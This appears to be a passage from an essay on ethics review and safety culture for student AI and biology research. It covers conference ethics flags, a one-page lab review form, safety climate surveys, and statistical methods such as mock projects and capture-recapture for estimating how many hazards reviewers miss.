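AI researchers care about conferences because they publish much of their best work there. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest, required every paper to discuss its possible good and bad effects on society, according to Ashurst and colleagues in *AI Ethics Statements* (2021). Technical reviewers could also flag papers for ethics specialists. Prunkl and colleagues report that they referred 13 of the thousands submitted, of which NeurIPS rejected four and accepted seven on conditions. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact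 Statements* (2021), note that the conference said little publicly about its ethics rejections. Researchers therefore had little chance to learn from them, much like iGEM teams that never hear about disqualifications.

The statements tended to be optimistic and to avoid discussing harms. *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (2025), which summarises earlier studies, suggests that authors may have considered how reviewers would judge an admission of risk. Researchers who wrote theoretical papers also found it hard to predict how their results would be used.

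NeurIPS later replaced the separate statement with a checklist. *HELICS*, a 2026 paper on generating artificial human genomes, reproduces some of the current questions. Authors say whether their research follows the conference's code of ethics and whether the paper discusses positive and negative impacts. They can answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable", with a short justification. *HELICS* answers "yes" to both and lists misuse, incomplete privacy protection and the representation of different ancestries as risks. The checklist makes the subject harder to forget, but authors can answer both questions truthfully without changing anything in response to a risk.

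Other conferences rely on specialist reviewers too. The computational linguistics conference NAACL sent about 150 papers to its ethics committee in 2021, conditionally accepted seven and later rejected one of them. After the Linux affair, IEEE S&P announced an ethics review board for 2022. At the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), reviewers tick a box to flag a concern, and the number of flagged papers rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026.

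ICLR publishes the reviews of rejected papers too. This let Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, compare 446 flagged papers with the new versions their authors released after a rejection or withdrawal.

| Change related to the flag | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None visible | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly wording | 153 | 34% |
| Methods, procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

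Nishi and colleagues also read the complete review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped them once the paper was rejected. One author told Nishi's team that review was closer to a "coin flip" than a reason to change the research.

Some of the 83% who left their methods alone may have been right to, since in most of the 25 histories only one reviewer out of three to five had raised the concern. The study also leaves out accepted papers, where a conference can insist on changes, and projects that authors abandoned because of a reviewer's concern. Even so, 17% is a low rate of change for a process meant to make research safer.

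The main problem with ethics review at conferences is that by then the authors have usually collected the data, trained the model and run most of the experiments. Rejecting the paper does not undo that work, and the authors can submit it to another conference, whose reviewers may not notice the problem. In 2023 USENIX Security, another computer security conference, accepted a paper despite significant ethical concerns about its experiments and attached a statement explaining those concerns. NAACL's organisers concluded in their *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* that ethics review should happen as far as possible before submission, and that a conference committee is not the best group to do it.

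Nishi and colleagues propose that authors confidentially disclose earlier ethics flags when they resubmit, so that a new ethics reviewer can check what happened. They also suggest an ethics submission before the full paper. Disclosure is easier to adopt, but it depends on authors being honest and rival conferences cooperating.

### Who should do the reviewing

| Reviewer | When it can act | What it can withhold | Expertise | Main weakness |
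|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funder | Before the project starts | The grant | Can assemble a mixed panel | Misses unfunded projects and may miss later changes |
| Conference | After most of the work | Publication at that conference | Strong on methods, with ethics specialists for some papers | Authors can go elsewhere |
| Department | At any stage | Computing time, space or approval of a thesis plan | Broad, but perhaps not in the right subfield | Colleagues dislike blocking one another |
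| Lab head | From the first conversation | Nearly everything a student needs | Knows the project best | Wants the paper to succeed |

Funders have the best combination of timing and leverage, and Stanford's results are the most encouraging here. But one lab can't make its funders set up a panel. The next best choice is the lab head, who hears students' ideas before anyone else. Lab heads can have conflicts of interest, however. In the Linux case, the professor who could have stopped the student was also a co-author of the paper. A lab head therefore needs readers from outside the lab, and if those readers object, the department should decide.

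### Researchers' objections

Researchers in a fast-moving field worry about delay. Stanford's review fits into a grant process that is already slow, and 25 of the 35 small projects needed no second round. A lab reviewing its own projects can promise an answer within five working days. The process has to stay small, though. Most of the Stanford researchers thought one page was about right, and nearly all said limits on their time would keep them out of a more burdensome process.

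The complaint that standards are vague is more convincing. One engineer said that the ESR's prompt amounted to "what do you think is wrong?", and others asked for examples or a training session. Panel members also disagreed about how aggressively to call out problems, much as experts judging iGEM projects had. Specific questions can reduce this disagreement, though no form will eliminate it. Examples helped the toxicity team recognise its problem, which suggests that a lab should attach two or three previously completed forms to the blank one.

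Others dismiss ethics review as paperwork, and the 153 papers that changed little besides wording partly support that view. Stanford had the same problem early on, when researchers would name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely. The ESR responded by asking how they would address the risk in the project's design. That question is better because a supervisor can check an answer like "we will remove the names before training." The form will still be paperwork for a harmless project, but an hour seems worth spending to catch the occasional harmful one.

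A less common objection is that reviewing colleagues damages friendships. Stanford keeps the first round of comments anonymous for this reason. Anonymity is harder to keep in a small department where everyone knows who works on what, so a lab there may do better with reviewers from another department or university.

### A minimum scheme for one lab

The scheme below borrows from Stanford and the new American policy, and nobody has tested it in this form. Before a project gets computing time or contacts anyone outside the lab, the student fills in one page:

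1. What will the finished system do, and for whom?
2. Whose accounts, websites, code or time will the work use, and have they agreed?
3. Who could get hurt if the system fails, or if it works well and someone misuses it?
4. What have you changed in the design because of that? If nothing, why not?
5. What will you publish, and what result would make you hold something back?
6. Does the project also need approval from an IRB or biosafety committee?

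Asking the second question would have exposed the central problem in both the Linux and Reddit studies. The last question is there because researchers mix up this kind of review with IRB review. In the first year of Stanford's review, 14 of 35 statements discussed matters that belonged with the IRB.

Two outside readers review the form. One should know the technique, and the other should know the people or places it might affect. Neither should be a co-author or depend on the lab head for a job. Two labs can supply readers for each other. Each reader independently rates their concern from 1 to 5 and writes a few sentences. If both give a 1 or 2, the project starts. A 3 or higher from either reader leads to a half-hour conversation with the student. If a reader still objects afterwards, the project waits for a decision from the head of department or a deputy with no stake in it. The lab head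 should agree to this in writing beforehand, since Zurich's committee could only advise.

Review takes little time. Suppose a lab starts 12 projects a year, each form takes an hour to write and half an hour for each reader to review, and four projects need a conversation between three people. Review would then take 30 hours a year, or an average of two and a half hours per project.

**A change in the project** can make the original answers out of date. The student should stop the affected part and send a revised form if the project starts using new kinds of data or involving people outside the lab, if the model behaves unexpectedly, or if the release plan changes. The readers need to review only what is new, which should take a few minutes.

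Suppose a doctoral student wants to build an AI agent that finds bugs in open-source software and submits patches. In the first form, the student plans to have the agent submit them automatically to 200 projects. One reader, who maintains such a project, gives the plan a 4 because volunteers would have to check hundreds of patches that might be wrong. After a conversation, the student decides to test the agent on bugs that developers have already fixed, and later to ask two projects whether they would accept patches that a person has checked first. The research question is the same, and the student has lost perhaps two days. Six months later, the agent is doing well and the student wants it to submit patches without a human check. The student then has to revise the form and get the two projects' agreement again.

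**The written record** contains every version of the form, the readers' comments, the decision and the name of the person who made it. Each promise needs a date and someone responsible for keeping it. The department should store the file and restrict access if the comments describe a way to cause harm. If a conference later flags the paper, the lab adds the flag and its response to the same file. The student can then show the next conference what changed, and a lab head who wants to resubmit the paper unchanged must record the reason.

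## Checking whether the programme works

A lab's file of forms, ratings and decisions shows that reviews took place, but not whether a student who sees an agent misbehave on a Sunday night would stop it and tell someone. An organiser has to collect evidence of that separately, and should start in the first year because it is hard to reconstruct later who asked what and when.

### Activity, behaviour and harm

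| Indicator | Examples | What it can show | How people can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | Forms filed, courses taken | Whether the programme reaches people | Copy last year's answers, click through the course |
| Behaviour | Questions asked early, plans changed, near misses reported | Whether students notice risks and act on them | Ask trivial questions, submit a bad plan in order to improve it |
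| Outcome | Injuries, leaks, misuse | Whether anyone came to harm | Keep quiet, or define "incident" narrowly |

Activity is easy to count and easy to overrate, as the count of safety sections on iGEM teams' wikis showed.

Behaviour is a closer measure of safety culture. An organiser can record when each team first asked a safety question and when it started work. If 40 of 60 teams asked something but only 10 asked before starting, most of the questions came too late to affect the design. To count how many teams changed their plans, the organiser should compare saved versions of the plans instead of asking the teams. Judges should not see these numbers, or teams will start asking questions and changing plans just to raise them.

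Harm is the most important outcome, but it is rare in student projects and people hide it. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) cites a US government audit suggesting that up to two-thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses go unreported, partly because workers fear discipline or losing a bonus. A prize for an accident-free season would therefore be a bad idea, since it would give students a reason to hide accidents.

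### Can a survey predict accidents?

Psychologists use the term *safety climate* for how much priority people think their workplace really gives to safety. A questionnaire can measure it fairly cheaply, and several meta-analyses have compared the answers with accident records.

Christian, Bradley and colleagues (2009) found a correlation of −0.39 between a group's safety climate and its accidents and injuries, across 13 samples with 421 groups. The correlation for individuals' own perceptions of safety climate was only −0.14, across 27 samples with 27,639 people. Roughly, a correlation of −0.39 means that about 37% of groups with a better-than-average climate would have more accidents than average, compared with 63% of groups with a worse one. At −0.14, the figures would be about 46% and 54%. A team's average answer is therefore much more useful than any one student's.

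*Safety climate and safety outcomes* (Jiang, Lavaysse and Probst, 2018), a newer meta-analysis, covers 120 samples and 81,213 people. It includes only individual perceptions of safety climate, and it also found a correlation of −0.14 with accidents and injuries. The correlation with safe behaviour was much stronger, at 0.49. Part of that gap may come from people describing both their workplace and their own conduct in the same questionnaire. In the earlier meta-analysis, 92% of the individual-level measures of behaviour and accidents were self-reports.

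Accidents also change how people see their workplace. Beus and colleagues separated studies that measured safety climate first from those that measured injuries first. Climate had a correlation of −0.24 with later injuries, and injuries had a correlation of −0.29 with later climate. The correlations weakened as researchers counted injuries over longer periods, so a team's survey results from March may be a poor guide to its safety in October.

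Good scores on a safety quiz are not good evidence of fewer accidents. Christian and colleagues found that safety knowledge correlated strongly with safe behaviour (0.61) but only weakly with accidents (−0.11), and the correlation with accidents was not statistically significant. That figure came from only three samples, so the true correlation may be stronger.

For a short survey, the most useful topic is probably whether the people in charge take safety seriously, which was the most reliable predictor of later injuries in Beus and colleagues' analysis. A student survey could use statements like these:

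- Our supervisor would rather miss a deadline than skip a safety check.
- I could report my own mistake without losing my place on the team.
- I know whom I would tell tonight if something went wrong.

A safety climate survey should leave out questions about how dangerous the work is. These measure the job more than the climate, and Beus and colleagues found that such irrelevant questions inflated the apparent link between past injuries and climate.

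Nearly all this evidence comes from workplaces such as factories, hospitals and oil platforms. Christian and colleagues included 920 people from university laboratories, but they were faculty, technicians and other staff, and the study measured participation in safety activities, not accidents. No known study has tested whether a climate survey predicts accidents in iGEM teams or AI groups. A link between survey results and workplace injuries also doesn't imply a link with deliberate misuse.

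### The international self-assessment framework

Biologists have their own, longer questionnaire. An international working group on biosafety and biosecurity culture (2020) adapted it from a nuclear industry model and published it as a working draft. The group's members include the iGEM Foundation and two community laboratories, Genspace and Baltimore Underground Science Space.

The questionnaire has four parts: management systems, the behaviour of leaders and staff, guiding principles, and beliefs and attitudes. Each part has 20 statements, which respondents rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with 0 for "not applicable" or "I don't know". Adding up the answers gives a percentage for each part. A score of up to 40% is red, 41% to 60% is yellow, and anything higher is green, meaning "adequate to excellent".

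Some of the statements would work well for students. One is that after a near miss people ask "what went wrong?" rather than "who was wrong?" Others concern whether staff can report problems without fear and whether the organisation cares more about biosafety than results.

The scoring is less convincing. Someone who neither agrees nor disagrees with 19 statements and agrees with one scores 61%, which is green. Someone at a small AI group who agrees with 12 statements and finds the other eight inapplicable scores 48%, which is yellow, although they disagreed with nothing. An organiser should leave inapplicable statements out of the total and count "I don't know" separately, because it is a real problem if a student doesn't know how to report an incident.

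The draft also contains near-duplicates, such as two statements about keeping an up-to-date list of who may access biological agents. An AI group could keep one and adapt it to cover who can use the team's accounts and upload its models.

The working group advises assessors to combine the scores with records, observation and interviews, and to compare people in different roles. If supervisors score reporting at 85% and students score it at 45%, the average hides the gap between them, which is the most important result. A few conversations with randomly chosen students would help explain it.

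Bao presented the framework alongside iGEM's own programme in 2023 and suggested that taking part in an assessment makes scientists think about safety. But the presentation reports no results from iGEM teams, and there is no known trial of the framework with student teams or AI groups. Eighty statements is also a lot to ask of volunteers. *Unmet Expectations*, a survey of life scientists that included graduate students, kept its questionnaire short by randomly giving each participant one of four versions. A student programme could divide the framework in the same way.

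Outsiders have tried to judge safety culture at AI companies from documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave xAI 75% for its "speak-up culture" because its published framework promises anonymous reporting and whistleblower protection. It also gave xAI some credit for risk culture because the company surveys employees, although the survey it quotes asks about future AI developments such as benchmark results. Written promises are useful, but only employees know whether they would trust them.

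### Why a season without incidents proves little

Suppose reviewers check 400 projects for serious hazards and find none. If each project has the same probability *p* of containing one, and reviewers never miss it, the chance of finding none is

(1 − *p*)⁴⁰⁰.

If reviewers check 400 projects in a season and find no hazardous ones, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 0.75%. At any higher rate, they would have found at least one case more than 95% of the time. Dividing 3 by the number of projects gives a quick estimate of this bound. A clean record across 400 projects is therefore still compatible with about three hazardous projects a season.

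If reviewers catch only half the cases, the bound doubles to about 1.5%, or six projects. Smaller programmes can conclude even less:

| Share of cases reviewers catch | Upper bound, 400 projects | Upper bound, 30 projects |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.75% | 9.5% |
| Half | 1.5% | 19% |
| One in ten | 7.5% | 95% |

The calculation assumes that projects are independent and equally likely to be hazardous, that reviewers have the same chance of catching every case, and that everyone agrees on what counts. These assumptions don't hold for real projects. Teams adopt the same new tools in the same year, and a reviewer who doesn't recognise a technique will miss every project that uses it. For the same reason, the absence of gene-drive declarations at iGEM since 2019 is weak evidence.

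Accident counts have a similar problem. If each project had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident, a contest with 400 projects and no safety programme would still have no serious accidents in 67% of its seasons. A programme that halved the risk would raise this to 82%. A few years of results would not be enough to tell the two contests apart.

### Why reviewers report so little research of concern

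Professional reviewers also find very little. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* (Rappert, 2014) collects figures from journals and funders that had started checking biology for possible misuse. In a sample of 16,000 manuscripts submitted to the American Society for Microbiology's journals, three went to extra biosecurity review. The Nature Publishing Group identified 28 of 74,000 biology submissions between 2005 and 2008 as having dual-use potential and rejected none of them for that reason. During this period the United States spent billions of dollars on biodefence research, much of it the kind of work most likely to raise concern.

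Dangerous research may be rare, but Rappert gives several reasons why reviews might miss it. Many scientists know little about misuse, yet some systems rely on them to flag their own work. Reviewers usually consider one paper at a time, and each adds only a little to what others have published, so they might overlook a line of research that deserves attention as a whole. They also tend to assume that research has benefits but expect someone to demonstrate its risks. Because organisations publish little about their reviews, nobody can learn much from the results.

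Scientists may be acting on more concerns than the formal systems record. In a 2007 survey, nearly one in six respondents said they had changed their research because of worries about bioterrorism, for example by not doing a project or by choosing different collaborators. Only 16% of those invited completed the survey, and people who cared about the subject were probably more likely to answer. Even so, the result gives a student programme good reason to ask teams what they decided *not* to do, since reviewers never see those decisions.

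A low number of flags could therefore mean that projects are safe, that reviewers are missing things, or that researchers dealt with problems earlier. To tell these apart, an organiser needs to know how often reviewers notice a hazard that is definitely there.

### Planting mock projects

Organisers can estimate how many risky projects reviewers catch by adding harmless mock projects to the real ones. For example, an organiser might mix 400 real forms with 20 mock forms, each describing a project that should go to an expert. If reviewers refer 14 of the mock forms, the estimated detection rate is 70%. With only 20 mock forms, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 88%, but this is still far better than guessing. If reviewers found no hazards in the real projects, a 70% detection rate would put the upper bound on the share of hazardous projects at about 1.1%. At half an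 hour per form, reading the mock forms would take ten hours.

Someone outside the review panel should write the mock forms, and reviewers should know in advance that some forms will be fake. One person should keep a list of the fakes so that nobody reports a nonexistent team to a university or the police. The forms don't need to include working methods. In an AI contest, a plan for a scheduling assistant could mention halfway down that the assistant will message real students without anyone checking. In a biology contest, a form could say that an altered gene would spread through wild insects, without explaining how.

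Some mock projects should contain obvious hazards and others unfamiliar ones, and the organiser should report the results for each group separately. An overall detection rate of 70% is less reassuring if reviewers caught every listed pathogen but missed every new technique. Mock projects can't test whether reviewers would catch hazards that the writer hasn't thought of, and their hazards may be easier to spot than those a real team is hiding.

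### Estimating what two reviewers both missed

Two reviewers can provide a second estimate by searching real projects independently. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch, mark and release some, then check how many of the next catch have marks.

Suppose reviewer A finds 12 projects that should have asked permission first, and reviewer B finds 10. Eight projects are on both lists. B therefore caught 8 of A's 12, or two-thirds. If B also caught two-thirds of all the cases, the total is

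12 × 10 / 8 = 15.

Together the reviewers found 14 different projects, so they probably both missed about one. If only four projects had been on both lists, the reviewers would have found 18 of an estimated 30 and missed about 12.

The method assumes that the reviewers don't confer and that every case is equally easy to find. In practice, both will usually catch the obvious cases and miss the obscure ones, which makes the estimate too low. Two biosafety officers with the same training might have agreed perfectly in 2016 while both missed the gene drive. Reviewers with different backgrounds, such as a security specialist and someone who builds AI agents, make a better pair. A third person should also check the flagged projects, because experts disagree about what deserves concern.

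Small numbers make the estimate unreliable, and with no overlap it cannot be calculated. The method therefore works better for common problems, such as failing to ask permission, than for serious hazards that may appear once in several years.

### When more near misses are good news

An organiser who makes reporting easier should expect the number of reports to rise, as it did when airlines promised not to punish pilots. The increase can look like failure to a funder or university that sees only the total.

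An anonymous survey at the end of the season can help to explain the rise. Suppose students recall 40 near misses in the first year, when the organiser received 10 reports. The next year they recall 36, and the organiser receives 27 reports. Near misses have fallen slightly, but reports have nearly tripled because students now report 75% of them instead of 25%. Real surveys will be less exact, since students will forget or misjudge some events. The difference between how many near misses happen and how many are reported also explains how Jiang and colleagues could find that people who perceived a better safety climate had slightly *fewer* near misses, errors and similar events (a correlation of −0.17), even though a good climate should encourage people to report them.

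The organiser should also read the reports, because more reports of small mistakes that students caught early are encouraging, but more reports of the same serious failure mean that nobody has fixed it. A target for the number of reports would only encourage students to send in trivial ones.

### The missing comparison with other biologists

There is no known controlled comparison of iGEM alumni with other biologists. By 2023 iGEM had more than 75,000 alumni, according to Bao, and some went on to work in biosecurity. But students who choose iGEM may already be more interested in responsible research, so we can't tell from their later careers what the competition changed.

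Universities with more suitable applicants than places on their iGEM team could run a fair test by drawing lots among them. Several years later, researchers could give everyone the same realistic problem, such as a colleague's request to skip a safety check, and compare how the two groups respond. If 30% of the unsuccessful applicants and 45% of the alumni raised a concern, a study would need about 160 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need more in practice, because teammates influence one another and some people would drop out. With about ten places per team, the study would need at least 16 teams, a small fraction of the teams in one iGEM season. This would measure the effect of iGEM as a whole. To test the safety programme itself, researchers would need to randomly give some teams an extra part of it, such as a mentor.
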